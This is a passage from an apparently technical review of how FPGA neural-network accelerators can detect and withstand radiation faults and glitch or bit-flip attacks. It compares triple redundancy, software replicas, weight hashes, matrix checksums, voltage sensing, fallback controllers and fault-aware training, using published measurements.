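Xilinx took a similar approach with a version of its DPU for satellites. In *Space DPU*, Vidmar, Maillard and colleagues (2021) used three copies of the small processor that controls the DPU but only one copy of the DPU itself. A scrubber repaired configuration memory in the background. If one of the three processors failed, the other two continued and checked each other, so the system could still detect the next fault but no longer correct it.

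The researchers tested the design in a proton beam on a commercial development board. They ran ResNet-18 and compared its labels with those it gave without radiation. The labels matched 94.4% of the time with ordinary training and 97.8% of the time when the network was trained to tolerate faults. The scrubber corrected more than 500 configuration errors in each group of runs.

The remaining 5.6% of wrong labels show that a tripled controller and a scrubber do not make an unprotected DPU reliable. Vidmar and colleagues ran no comparison without these protections, so their test doesn't show how many errors the protections prevented. They also don't report separately how much logic or power the protections used.

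One DPU in this design uses 704 DSP slices, and the space-grade chip intended for it has 2,760. Three DPUs would need 2,112, so they might fit if the other resources and the satellite's power supply were sufficient.

Users of the DPU can't triple only its weakest parts, because AMD keeps the design confidential. An open design removes that obstacle but isn't safer by itself. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes a beam test on an FPGA in which radiation silently corrupted outputs and made the accelerator unavailable.

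### A replica in software

Many FPGA chips include an ordinary processor that is mostly idle while the accelerator runs. In *Emulated Integrity Replica*, Malik, Suvizi and colleagues (2026) use this processor to run a software copy of the accelerator. Two of them also worked on the clock-glitch attack in *Precision Strike*.

The system uses two models of the same circuit. A fast model, Rabbit, calculates the expected output and compares it with the real output at certain checkpoints. If they differ, a slow model, Tortoise, simulates every gate and flip-flop from a saved copy of the accelerator's state to work out what the state should be now. The processor writes that state into the FPGA, and the accelerator continues from there.

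The researchers tried this on a Zynq-7000 chip with eleven circuits, including single layers of neural networks. Duplication roughly doubled the logic in each circuit, while the software replica added none. The researchers report that duplication also increased power from 2.97 to 4.90 watts for a fully connected layer and from 3.21 to 6.52 watts for a convolutional layer. These figures cover only the FPGA part of the chip, so they leave out the energy the processor spends on the replica. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained the power figures.

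The replica's main drawback is that it is slow. The accelerator finished the fully connected layer in about 44 microseconds, but Rabbit needed 585. While the layer runs, the processor can check only 311 of the layer's 4,096 multiplications, or 7.6%. Malik and colleagues propose checking the 30% with the largest products, because in their LeNet-5 simulations, those included every fault in the fully connected layers that changed a label. That check takes about 170 microseconds, four times as long as the layer, so either the accelerator waits or many results go unchecked.

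Repairs are slower still. Saving the accelerator's state took about 31 milliseconds, comparing it with the replica took 39, finding the correct state took 32 and writing it back took 6. The last two steps add up to about 38 milliseconds, although the paper describes the downtime after detection as a few milliseconds. In that time, a controller that produces 100 outputs a second would miss three or four. Larger circuits could take much longer to repair, since Tortoise took 359 milliseconds to simulate a convolutional layer that the FPGA computes in 0.27.

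The saved state must also predate the fault, so the system has to keep saving its state during normal operation. Each save takes 31 milliseconds, which is too slow to repeat after every layer of a fast network.

The researchers report detecting at least 95% of faults, which they emulated by changing data read back from the FPGA, not by disturbing the running circuit. They assume that the processor and its memory stay correct. Radiation would rarely hit both the processor and the accelerator at once, but a glitch on a shared power supply might disrupt both. The replica is better separated from the accelerator than a second copy in the same logic would be, because it runs different operations at different times. However, nobody seems to have tested the replica against a glitch.

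### Placing layers according to their sensitivity

Some devices divide a network's layers among several accelerators. In *AFarePart* (2025), Debnath, Guha and colleagues suggested taking faults into account when assigning the layers, an idea they developed further in *RAPID-DNN* (2026). Their software injects random bit flips into each layer to find the most sensitive ones, then searches for an assignment that keeps delay, energy and expected accuracy loss low.

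Both papers rely on simulation, and the accelerators are models of two custom chips, Eyeriss and SIMBA, not FPGAs. *RAPID-DNN* tested five image classifiers with one flipped bit in 10% of the values. Average accuracy was 57.3% with its arrangement, compared with 47.5% for one chosen only for speed and energy. Estimated delay rose by 2.4% and energy by 3.3%. At a fault rate of 1%, which is still very high, accuracy improved by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

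The source of the improvement is unclear. Moving a sensitive layer should help only if faults are rarer or less harmful on the other accelerator. But the two accelerators use the same 16-bit format, and the paper lists no separate fault rates for them.

The two papers' results are also hard to reconcile. *AFarePart* considered only flips in the lowest four bits of each 16-bit number. With those faults in both the inputs and the weights, AlexNet's accuracy was 41.5% under the ordinary arrangement and 69.2% under the new one. In *RAPID-DNN*, flips in the same four bits had almost no effect on any network, including AlexNet. *AFarePart* injected faults at a higher rate, but even if all four bits flip, a value changes by at most 15 steps on a scale of 65,536. Neither paper explains how such small changes could reduce accuracy so much.

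The idea could still be useful on an FPGA where one region really is better protected, for example by TMR. The researchers have left tests on FPGAs for future work.

### Measured costs

The overheads below come from designs built for real FPGAs. The table omits power because none of these papers gives both a power figure and the method used to measure it. The tests used either radiation or emulated bit flips, so the benefits may not hold against voltage or clock glitches.

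| Protection | Circuit | Faults | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TMR (Carney and colleagues) | Multipliers on a Virtex-6 | Emulated | 314% more LUTs | 1.9 times as many flips before failure |
| Full TMR (Libano and colleagues) | Flower classifier on a Zynq-7000 | Neutron beam | About 200% more logic | 85% fewer errors |
| TMR for the hidden layer (Libano and colleagues) | The same flower classifier | Neutron beam | 45% more logic | 64% fewer errors |
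| TMR for the last layer (Libano and colleagues) | Digit classifier on a Zynq UltraScale+ | Neutron beam | 8% more logic | 14% fewer wrong labels |
| Duplication (Malik and colleagues) | Fully connected layer on a Zynq-7000 | None reported | 101% more LUTs | Not reported |
| Software replica (Malik and colleagues) | The same fully connected layer | Emulated | No extra logic; 0.6 ms for a full check and about 38 ms for a repair | At least 95% of faults detected |

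## Can faults be caught before the output is used?

Running a second copy of a network to check the first doubles the computation. Detectors that need less computation check only one thing, such as the stored weights, the sums in a layer or the chip's voltage, and miss faults that leave it unchanged. A detector also has to finish before the machine acts on the output.

### Checking the stored weights

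The simplest check on stored data is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the total number of ones even. A single bit flip makes the total odd, which reveals the fault but not its position. Two flips make the total even again, so the check misses them.

An error-correcting code uses several parity bits, each covering a different selection of the data. In a seven-bit version, positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the parity bits and the other four hold data. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4 to 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. The sum of their numbers, 2 + 4 = 6, gives the position of the flipped bit, so the circuit flips it back. One more parity bit over the whole group lets the circuit tell single flips, which it can correct, from double flips, which it can only detect.

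The standard code for memory does the same with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more memory. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) describes a way to avoid using this extra memory. In the 8-bit format, the top two bits of any weight between −64 and 63 are equal, so one of them is redundant. The method trains the network so that seven of every eight weights are in this range, then stores seven check bits in the redundant positions.

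Three flips in one group of bits can defeat a code of this kind, and may make the circuit change a bit that was correct. Three random flips rarely fall in the same group, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip could put them there.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger code to prevent this. It protects the top bits of the most sensitive layers and hides the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive ones, so it needs no extra memory. A secret key determines which weights share a group. In simulation, 500 chosen flips overloaded 9 to 49 groups when neighbouring weights were grouped. When the key scattered the weights, the flips overloaded no group in five of six settings. The tests assume that flips never hit the layers that carry the check bits.

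### Hashes and spread-out codes

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, detect changes with a hash, a short number calculated from all the weights in a layer. The device stores the correct hash in advance and recalculates it while the network runs. The calculation uses a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and goes through the weights one at a time:

new hash = table[old hash XOR next weight]

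XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. With 2-bit numbers, the table might turn 0 into 2, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 1. Starting from zero, the weights 1, 3 and 2 give the hashes 0, 1 and 1. If the top bit of the second weight flips, that weight changes from 3 to 1 and the hashes become 0, 0 and 3, so the final hash is 3 instead of 1.

A change to one weight always changes the final hash, because the table never gives the same output for two different inputs. If several weights in a layer change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that the hash stays the same. An attacker can't easily choose changes that preserve the hash, because the device reads the weights in a secret order.

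Javaheripi and Koushanfar simulated the gradient-based bit-flip attack described earlier on six image classifiers, 50 times each. Hashing the one to five most sensitive layers was enough to detect every attack. There were no false alarms, since unchanged weights always give the same hash.

The paper assumes that the attacker knows which layers have hashes, but the simulated attack did not try to avoid those layers. Since Yao and colleagues' search still worked when it could not use the most damaging bits, an attacker might succeed by targeting only the unhashed layers. Hashing every layer would close this gap but take longer.

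The time the check takes matters more on a fast accelerator. On an embedded board with a CPU and a GPU but no FPGA, the check for ResNet18 took 0.7 milliseconds, less than 0.4% of the 198.5 milliseconds the GPU needed to classify an image. The same 0.7 milliseconds would be about 8% of the 8.5 milliseconds a DPU needs for ResNet50. An accelerator also reads many weights at once, so an FPGA version would need several hash circuits running in parallel to keep up.

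*RADAR* (2021) uses a small checksum for each group of weights instead. When a checksum is wrong, the device sets the whole group to zero, which usually does less harm than leaving one very large weight in place. After ten chosen flips had cut a network's accuracy to below 1%, this method restored accuracy to above 69%.

*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) makes weights harder to corrupt by storing each one as a longer bit pattern, chosen so that the changes attackers want most require many flips. In the usual 4-bit format, one flip turns the weight 5 (0101) into −3 (1101). In the paper's example, the same change takes seven flips with DeepNcode. This could help a great deal against Rowhammer, which can rarely flip several exact bits.

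All the attack results below come from simulated flips.

| Method | Extra memory | Result against chosen flips | Time or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javaheripi and Koushanfar | Up to 1.3 kilobytes | All attacks detected | 0.1 to 1.8 ms on an embedded board |
| *RADAR* | 5.6 kilobytes for ResNet-18 | About 96% detected | Under 1% more time, in simulation |
| Velčický and colleagues | 50% to 125% of the network | 6.6 to 12.4 times as many flips needed | Negligible extra time, according to the paper |
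| Rahaman and colleagues | None | ResNet-18 restored from 10.1% to 94.9% accuracy | 0.41% more area in a custom chip design |

The 0.41% overhead is for a circuit that detects single flips, not for the stronger correction. The extra memory DeepNcode needs would be hard to accept in a circuit that keeps its weights in block RAM, where space is scarce.

A check on the weights can catch the *Deep-Dup* attack, which corrupts them on their way to the chip, only if it runs after they arrive. No check on the weights can catch a fault in the multiplication that follows.

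### Checking the arithmetic

A matrix checksum can catch a fault before the output is used by comparing sums of a matrix multiplication's results with sums predicted from its inputs. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that convolutional layers can also be treated as matrix multiplication.

Take this multiplication:

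[[1, 2], [3, 4]] × [[5, 6], [7, 8]] = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The column sums of the result can be predicted from the column sums of the first matrix, which are 4 and 6. Multiplying these by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The actual sums, 19 + 43 and 22 + 50, match.

Now suppose the bit worth 32 flips in the last number, changing 50 to 18. The second column then adds up to 40, which is 32 too low. The row sums show which number in that column is wrong. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of the result should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The first row's sum is correct, but the second row adds up to 43 + 18 = 61, which is also 32 too low. The error must be in the second row and second column, and adding 32 to that number corrects it.

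Multiplying two 64 by 64 matrices takes 262,144 products. Each prediction takes 4,096, so the two checks together add about 3% more products. In the tiny example, they double the number of products.

*FT-CNN* (2020) applies checksums to convolutional layers and uses a second, weighted sum to locate errors. It multiplies each block of results by its position before adding. If the plain sum is off by 32 and the weighted sum by 96, the error is in position 96 ÷ 32 = 3. This works when there is only one error.

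Many controllers process one input at a time. For a fully connected layer, the designer can then sum the neurons' weights in advance and store the totals as one extra neuron, whose output should equal the sum of the other neurons' outputs. In a final layer with 1,000 classes, this adds 0.1% more multiplications. Comparing the two values should catch most glitches like those of Ordoñez and Yang, which raised some class scores and lowered others, unless the changes cancel. Nobody seems to have tested this on a DPU, and it would be difficult to add inside the engine because AMD keeps the design confidential.

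Checksums work well on integer accelerators because the two sums must match exactly. Floating-point rounding can make the sums differ slightly, so the designer has to allow a tolerance, and a small error can go undetected.

The checksum must use the original weights. If a weight has already changed when the circuit adds them up, the predicted sum contains the same error as the output's sum, so the two still match.

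### Steps that checksums leave out

After the multiplication, the accelerator scales its totals back to 8 bits, rounds them and applies a function such as ReLU. The sums no longer match after these steps. For example, dividing 19 and 43 by 10 and rounding gives 2 and 4, which add up to 6, but dividing the original sum, 62, by 10 gives 6.2. ReLU has a larger effect. It turns −5 and 12, which add up to 7, into 0 and 12, which add up to 12.

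The circuit therefore has to compare the sums before rescaling, and faults after that point need another check. These faults include the flipped scaling factor that Gongye and Fei found could ruin a network, and the argmax fault in *Precision Strike*. Rescaling and argmax need far less hardware than the multiplications, so a designer might be able to duplicate them.

Argmax can also be checked with a second pass that confirms no other score is higher than the winner's, which adds little overhead. In the earlier example, the glitched circuit reported class D with a score of 41, and a second pass would find C's score of 85. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to glitch both passes.

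*A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a preprint without peer review, tested a check on softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. The researchers used physical glitches on a microcontroller, not an FPGA. In softmax, a loop calculates a number for each class, and each number is then divided by their total. A clock glitch ended the loop after the first class and left the other numbers at zero. The first class then got a probability of 1 for nearly every image, and accuracy fell from 97.74% to 9.77%.

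Checking only that the probabilities add up to 1 would not have caught the fault, because 1 and nine zeros also add up to 1. The protected version therefore calculates the numbers a second time before adding up the probabilities, and also counts the passes through each loop. In the reported tests, it detected every glitch and stopped the device. The tests did not include a second glitch aimed at the check.

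### Limits on intermediate values

Range limits, like those Wan and colleagues tested on a simulated drone, can protect a network without repeating its arithmetic. Clipping replaces an abnormal value with the nearest allowed one instead of skipping it. Ranger, a well-known version, adds these limits to an already trained network.

Suppose the neuron from the earlier examples normally outputs between 0 and 60, and the limit is 66. If a flipped weight raises its output from 52 to 212, clipping reduces that to 66. But if the top bit of the weight +5 flips, the total becomes −1,228 and ReLU turns it into zero. Zero is within the normal range, so the fault passes the check even though the neuron no longer responds to that input.

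Clipping suits classifiers better than controllers. A classifier only needs the right class to score highest, so a roughly correct value is often good enough. Ma and Bloom (2026) point out in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that networks with continuous outputs depend on the exact size of their intermediate values, so clipping can do harm or have no effect. Storing weights as 8-bit integers also prevents the enormous values that clipping handles best.

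Ma and Bloom instead look for values that break a pattern. They train the network so that a few smooth waves can describe most of each row of weights. If a row should read 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and a flip turns 13 into 77, the new value stands out even if 77 is allowed elsewhere. The program then estimates the right value from the rest of the row.

The method was tested on six tasks with continuous outputs, using simulated bursts of radiation damage. If users accepted a 5% larger error, the network could run about twice as long before its weights had to be reloaded, compared with 1.6 times as long with a standard error-correcting code. If they accepted a 50% larger error, the code gave almost no benefit, probably because a third of the simulated strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. The repair runs in software, and the tests did not include bit flips chosen by an attacker.

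*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) monitors whole layers. Small counters record statistics such as the share of zeros, and a classifier decides whether they look normal. The classifier was up to 98% accurate on image networks and 74% to 95% accurate on language models. In a custom chip design, the monitoring added about 10% to the running time and less than 4% to the area.

A detection accuracy of 98% may not be enough for a controller. If 2% of normal results triggered an alarm, a controller producing 100 outputs a second would raise about two false alarms every second. A designer also needs to know how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are missed attacks, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

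### Watching the voltage

On-chip voltage sensors can detect faults by measuring fluctuations in the supply voltage. When a fault changes the network's weights, different bits switch during the computation, so the voltage fluctuates differently. Meyers (2026) tested this on two FPGA boards in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

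The detector divides the readings from each inference into short windows and adds up each window's readings. It compares every sum with a threshold learned from normal and faulty runs, then combines the results into a score. The accelerator needs no changes.

Meyers used three small FINN networks with 1-bit weights and emulated faults by rewriting 1% to 10% of the weights at random. In other tests, extra circuits forced some neurons' outputs to a constant value. The detector was trained only on changed weights, but it recognised these faults too.

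A detector often can't reliably identify a fault from a single inference. In one example, the detector catches 95% of faulty inferences but raises an alarm for 36% of normal ones. If it reports a fault only after at least 9 alarms in 11 inferences, the false-alarm rate falls below 1%. This only works if the fault affects most of the 11 inferences, so it suits changed weights much better than a single glitch.

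In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, a poster about the same research, Meyers claims "sub-second fault detection with negligible hardware overhead". The thesis supports the sub-second claim for most of the tests. The detection times it lists range from 0.05 to 1.43 seconds at 30 to 60 images a second. But when 2% of the weights were flipped in a network that recognises traffic signs, the detector needed 271 to 563 inferences, or 9 to 19 seconds at 30 images a second. With 1% flipped, it did not detect the fault in an acceptable time, though accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

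The detector used only about 0.1% of the smaller FPGA's look-up tables, but the four sensors used 3.9%, about a fifth as many as the smallest network. Meyers says one sensor would be enough, which would reduce the sensors' share to about a twentieth of the network's. In a related experiment on unfamiliar inputs, similar sensors and their detector used nearly a quarter of the system's power.

An attacker who chooses bits carefully changes far fewer than 1% of the weights. Changes as small as the 13 bit flips that ruined ResNet-18 would probably be lost in the normal fluctuations. A voltage glitch is easier to detect because the sensor can measure the voltage drop directly and raise an alarm immediately.

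A clock glitch may leave the voltage unchanged, so a designer may also want to monitor the clock. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues showed on a microcontroller that voltage glitches also disturb the clock signal. A small neural network could tell normal operation from glitches that might cause faults and from those that reset the device. They recorded the signals with an oscilloscope, so this was not yet an on-chip detector. They also note that specialised glitch detectors need careful tuning and often detect only certain types of glitch.

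### A chip with built-in checks

Maji, Lee and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University built an accelerator that checks both its weights and its computations. The accelerator, described in *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, is a custom 28-nanometre chip, not an FPGA. Their test application checks thumbprints for a smart card.

One defence replaces the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight with a parity bit, which hardly affects accuracy, and then encrypts the weights in blocks of 64. The chip decrypts each block and checks every parity bit. Parity alone misses two flips in the same weight, but here even one flip in the encrypted data scrambles many weights in the block. If each of the 64 weights then has a one-half chance of passing its check, the whole block passes with a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.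 The same method protects the network's input.

The encryption circuit also acts as a glitch sensor. It runs alongside the network and checks its own internal state with parity bits. A pulse strong enough to disturb the multipliers will probably disturb this circuit too. When the circuit finds an error, the chip stops before the next neuron runs, so the fault never reaches the output.

Maji and colleagues attacked the chip with an electromagnetic probe at its most vulnerable spot, making 100,000 attempts each on the weights, the input and the computation. The chip detected every fault, so the true miss rate for this particular attack is very likely below 0.003%. A later journal article, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, extends the work to clock glitches.

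The protection added 5.9% to the chip's area and 37% to the energy for each multiplication and addition. Both figures would differ on an FPGA because the encryption would have to run in programmable logic. The glitch sensor works only if the disturbance reaches it. The probe was 4 millimetres wide, but a laser can hit one small part of a chip and might corrupt a multiplier without touching the encryption circuit.

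### Screening designs on shared FPGAs

A cloud provider that lets several customers share an FPGA can try to reject harmful circuits before they run. Screening software searches a design for suspicious structures, such as ring oscillators, and can check whether every signal meets the timing condition.

Attackers can get past such checks, as Xu and colleagues did with their power-wasting neural network. Stricter rules would also reject useful designs, such as those that save power through clock gating.

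The provider could simulate a design to estimate its highest power use, but power use depends on the input data. A circuit with a 64-bit input has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of consecutive inputs, far too many to simulate, and an attacker needs only one pair that makes most of the circuit switch at once.

Screening therefore works best when the provider also limits circuits while they run. The provider could place voltage sensors around each customer's region and stop the clock of any circuit that causes repeated dips. The first dip might still corrupt a neighbour's result. If two customers become active at once, it may also be hard to tell from the sensor readings which one is responsible.

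A company that buys circuit blocks for its own controller faces a similar problem, but it can demand the source files and measure the block's power use with realistic data. These checks might still miss a block that activates only on a rare input.

### After an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond safely. The simplest response is to recompute the result. Maji and colleagues' chip can recompute it or request the weights again, and it alerts the user if the errors continue.

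Recomputing works for transient faults if there is enough time. A 100 Hz control loop needs a new command every 10 milliseconds, so a network that takes 3 milliseconds can run again before the deadline, but one that takes 8.5 milliseconds can't. If the fault is persistent, the device first has to reload the weights or the circuit, and the machine needs another source of commands in the meantime.

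The system could repeat the last good command. The vehicle in the earlier example steers towards the centre of its lane ten times a second. When it is 0.5 m right of the centre, the network commands a speed of 1 m/s to the left. If the vehicle repeats that command once, it ends up at 0.30 m instead of 0.32 m, which hardly matters. After ten steps with the same command, it is 0.5 m left of the centre and still moving away. Repeating a command can therefore bridge a brief fault, but not a long repair.

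For longer faults, the machine can switch to a simple backup controller. A vehicle, for example, might use a fixed rule to slow down and follow the lane markings. A rule with a few multiplications is much easier to test than a neural network and small enough to run in three copies. The backup should have its own power supply and, if possible, its own sensor. A backup on the same chip as the FPGA might fail at the same time as the network.

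An attacker can also trigger alarms to force the machine into its backup mode. That mode must therefore be safe for long periods, and the machine shouldn't switch back to the neural network just because one result looks normal.

If a monitor's fault detector raises an alarm, the monitor should report that it is not working rather than repeat its last result, which would usually be "normal".

### Limiting the damage before the alarm

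In a 100 Hz loop, a detector that takes one second to catch a fault lets about 100 commands through. Suppose the vehicle receives commands at this rate, and a fault reverses its steering rule when it is 0.1 m from the centre. If each command increases that distance by 2%, the vehicle is about 0.72 m off centre after one second. A detector that needed only three commands would raise the alarm at about 0.11 m.

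A small circuit between the network and the motor can reduce this risk by limiting the size of each command and how much it may change from one step to the next. For example, if the vehicle is driving straight and its sideways speed may not exceed 1 m/s or change by more than 0.2 m/s per step, the circuit cuts a single faulty command of 5 m/s to at most 0.2 m/s. The vehicle then moves 2 millimetres sideways instead of 5 centimetres.

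The limits help less against a persistent fault. If every command is 5 m/s, the limited speed reaches 1 m/s after five steps, and the vehicle moves 0.98 m in the first second. Without limits, it would move 5 m. This gives the designer a simple estimate:

greatest drift ≈ speed limit × time until the backup takes over

If a wall is 0.4 m away and the speed limit is 1 m/s, detection and switching together must take less than 0.4 seconds. KIT's detector met that target in some tests but not in others. The designer could instead lower the speed limit to 0.4 m/s, which would allow one second.

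Tight limits also slow down correct commands. With a limit of 0.2 m/s per step, the vehicle needs 50 milliseconds to reach its full sideways speed in an emergency, but with a limit of 0.01 m/s per step it would need one second, which may be too long to avoid an obstacle.

Some harmful commands are always within the limits, such as the reversed gripper commands in Gao and colleagues' tests. To prevent those, the designer would need a rule that accounts for the situation, for example one that keeps the gripper closed while the arm is carrying something.

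## Can number formats and training make a network tolerate faults?

A designer can also change the network itself so that undetected faults do less harm. A smaller number format limits how far a bit flip can move a value, and training can prepare the network for wrong values.

### What a smaller format changes

Storing weights as integers limits the damage from a single flip, as in the earlier example of the weight 0.05. Using 8-bit integers also leaves fewer bits for radiation to flip. ResNet50's weights take up 819 million bits in the 32-bit format and 205 million in the 8-bit format, so at the same upset rate per bit, the 8-bit version has a quarter as many flips.

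But each remaining bit matters more. Ma and Bloom found that in 8-bit networks, the top bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage from single flips, the next bit for 31.6% and the other six together for 12.8%. A random flip has a one in four chance of hitting one of the top two bits.

In *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability*, Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2020) injected faults into neural networks on FPGAs. Using 1-bit weights in the convolutional layers made a design up to 39% less sensitive to radiation, but raised the share of errors that changed the predicted label by 12%.

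If that 12% is a relative increase, the rate of wrong labels falls by about a third (0.61 × 1.12 = 0.68). If it means 12 percentage points, the result depends on the starting share. Wrong labels would become about a quarter less frequent if that share were 50%, but about a third more frequent if it were 10%.

In a follow-up experiment, described in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability*, Libano, Rech and colleagues used a neutron beam to cause physical faults in FPGA networks. An 8-bit integer design could complete over six times as many fault-free runs as a 32-bit floating-point design, a figure that reflects speed as well as resistance to radiation. Adding parallel hardware made a design more sensitive to radiation, but the extra speed generally made up for it.

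A controller that needs 100 outputs a second gains less from that speed, because radiation can still hit its circuit while it waits for the next input. Its benefit from the 8-bit format may therefore be less than sixfold.

### One pulse, four formats

In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) compared number formats under physical attack. They loaded the weights of four ImageNet classifiers, one piece at a time, into a 4-megabyte memory chip and hit the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse. They then read the damaged weights back and ran the networks on a graphics processor. The chip was ordinary memory without error correction, not an FPGA.

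The pulse flipped 6% to 7.5% of the bits in the chip on average, whatever the format. That is at least two million bits, far more than the 13 chosen flips that ruined ResNet-18. In 32-bit or 16-bit floating point, all three ResNet classifiers fell almost to the 0.1% accuracy of random guessing. The table shows the networks that kept some of their accuracy, and the 32-bit VGG-11 for comparison.

| Network and format | Before the pulse | First layers hit | Middle layers hit | Last layers hit |
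|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34, 8-bit integer | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
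| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |

The 8-bit format tolerated the faults best, but no format helped when the pulse hit the first layers. The most impressive result came from VGG-11 with damage in the middle layers, but it was also due in large part to the network's size. Most of its weights are in one very large fully connected layer, and a pulse changed only about 0.6% of them.

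Floating-point networks failed mainly because the format reserves some bit patterns for "not a number", which integer formats do not. Each pulse turned about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights, or some 13,000, into this value. Any sum that includes one of them also becomes "not a number", so the error spreads through the later layers.

The kind of damage may also have been less harmful to integer weights. Many bytes ended up as 11111110 or 11111111. Breier and colleagues treat these as extreme values, but in the usual signed 8-bit format they stand for −2 and −1. The pulse may therefore have moved many integer weights close to zero instead of making them very large. Another memory chip might fail in a more harmful way.

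The comparison between 8 and 4 bits is also uneven. The same 4 megabytes hold twice as many 4-bit weights, so each pulse damaged a larger part of the 4-bit network.

### Removing weights

Pruning shrinks a network by removing the weights that contribute least. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, studied its effect on a network that labels each pixel of a driving scene, for example as road, vegetation or sky. They removed 99% of the network's 31 million weights and other trained values, then flipped single bits in software and counted the pixels whose labels changed.

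In the 32-bit floating-point version, bit flips did more harm after pruning. Many weights in the original network hardly affected the result, so flips in them did no damage. Pruning removed those weights, and errors increased most in the layers that lost the most weights.

But the pruned network also stores only a hundredth as many bits. If radiation hits each bit equally often, the average flip would have to do 100 times as much harm to cancel that advantage. The benefit is probably smaller for an FPGA's configuration memory, because pruning cut the number of operations by only 75% and the circuit may not shrink as much as the weights.

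This may explain why other studies disagree about pruning. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite one that found pruned networks more resilient because they take up less of the chip and finish sooner. Breier and colleagues cite a simulation in which pruning made networks more sensitive to bit flips. Both findings can be true, because a smaller, faster network is exposed to fewer flips and so can fail less often per year even if each flip is more likely to cause a failure.

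The segmentation study also shows how a designer can predict some damage without injecting any faults. The last layer has six biases, one for each class. If the top exponent bit of a positive bias flips, the bias becomes enormous and every pixel is assigned to that class. If the class normally covers 45% of the pixels, the other 55% change. The same flip makes a negative bias so low that no pixel is assigned to its class. The predicted average over the six biases is that 37% of the pixels change, and the measured average was 34%.

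The most sensitive numbers were the multipliers in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs. A single flip could turn a multiplier between 1 and 2 into "not a number". Merging this step into the preceding layer removed the multipliers but made some biases larger and more vulnerable.

Converting the network to 8 bits prevents the weights from becoming "not a number", but the researchers' conversion method keeps the biases at 32 bits, which leaves the weakness that Abumandour and colleagues exploited.

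### Training with faults

Fault-aware training exposes a network to faults while it learns. Noto (2025), in *Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Turin, developed a version for quantised networks. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a batch of training images through the network. After each layer, replace a small, randomly chosen share of the intermediate values with random ones.
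2. Compare the outputs with the correct labels and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate the gradients, but set them to zero at the replaced values, so that the random numbers don't directly determine how the weights change.
4. Adjust the weights, then repeat with new images and new faults.

In a 4-bit format that runs from 0 to 15, for example, a 3 might become an 11. At a fault rate of 5%, about 500 of a layer's 10,000 values would be replaced in each run. The network can keep its loss low only if it doesn't depend too much on any single value.

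Noto starts with a network that already works and raises the fault rate by one percentage point per pass through the training data until it reaches the target rate. It also trains the network without faults some of the time, because training only with faults can make the network less accurate on a fault-free chip.

The table shows software results for ResNet20, a small image classifier with 4-bit weights and intermediate values, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

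| Values replaced during the test | Ordinary training | Trained with 1% faults | Trained with 5% faults | Trained with 10% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 87.9% |
| 1% | 84.0% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| 3% | 46.5% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| 5% | 17.7% | 58.9% | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 12.9% | 54.4% | 76.7% |

Training with faults helps most when the fault rate in training is close to the rate in use. The rates in the table are far higher than radiation would normally cause. When only one value in 10,000 was wrong, the ordinary network still scored 90.2%, which left little room for improvement. The high rates are more relevant to a glitch that corrupts many values at once.

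The number format also affected the results. With ordinary training and 1% of values replaced, an eight-layer classifier called CNV scored 80.5% in a 2-bit format but only 43.6% in an 8-bit format. A coarse format rounds away many small errors. For example, if an error changes a total from 2.1 to 2.3, rounding to whole numbers still gives 2, but rounding to tenths keeps the error.

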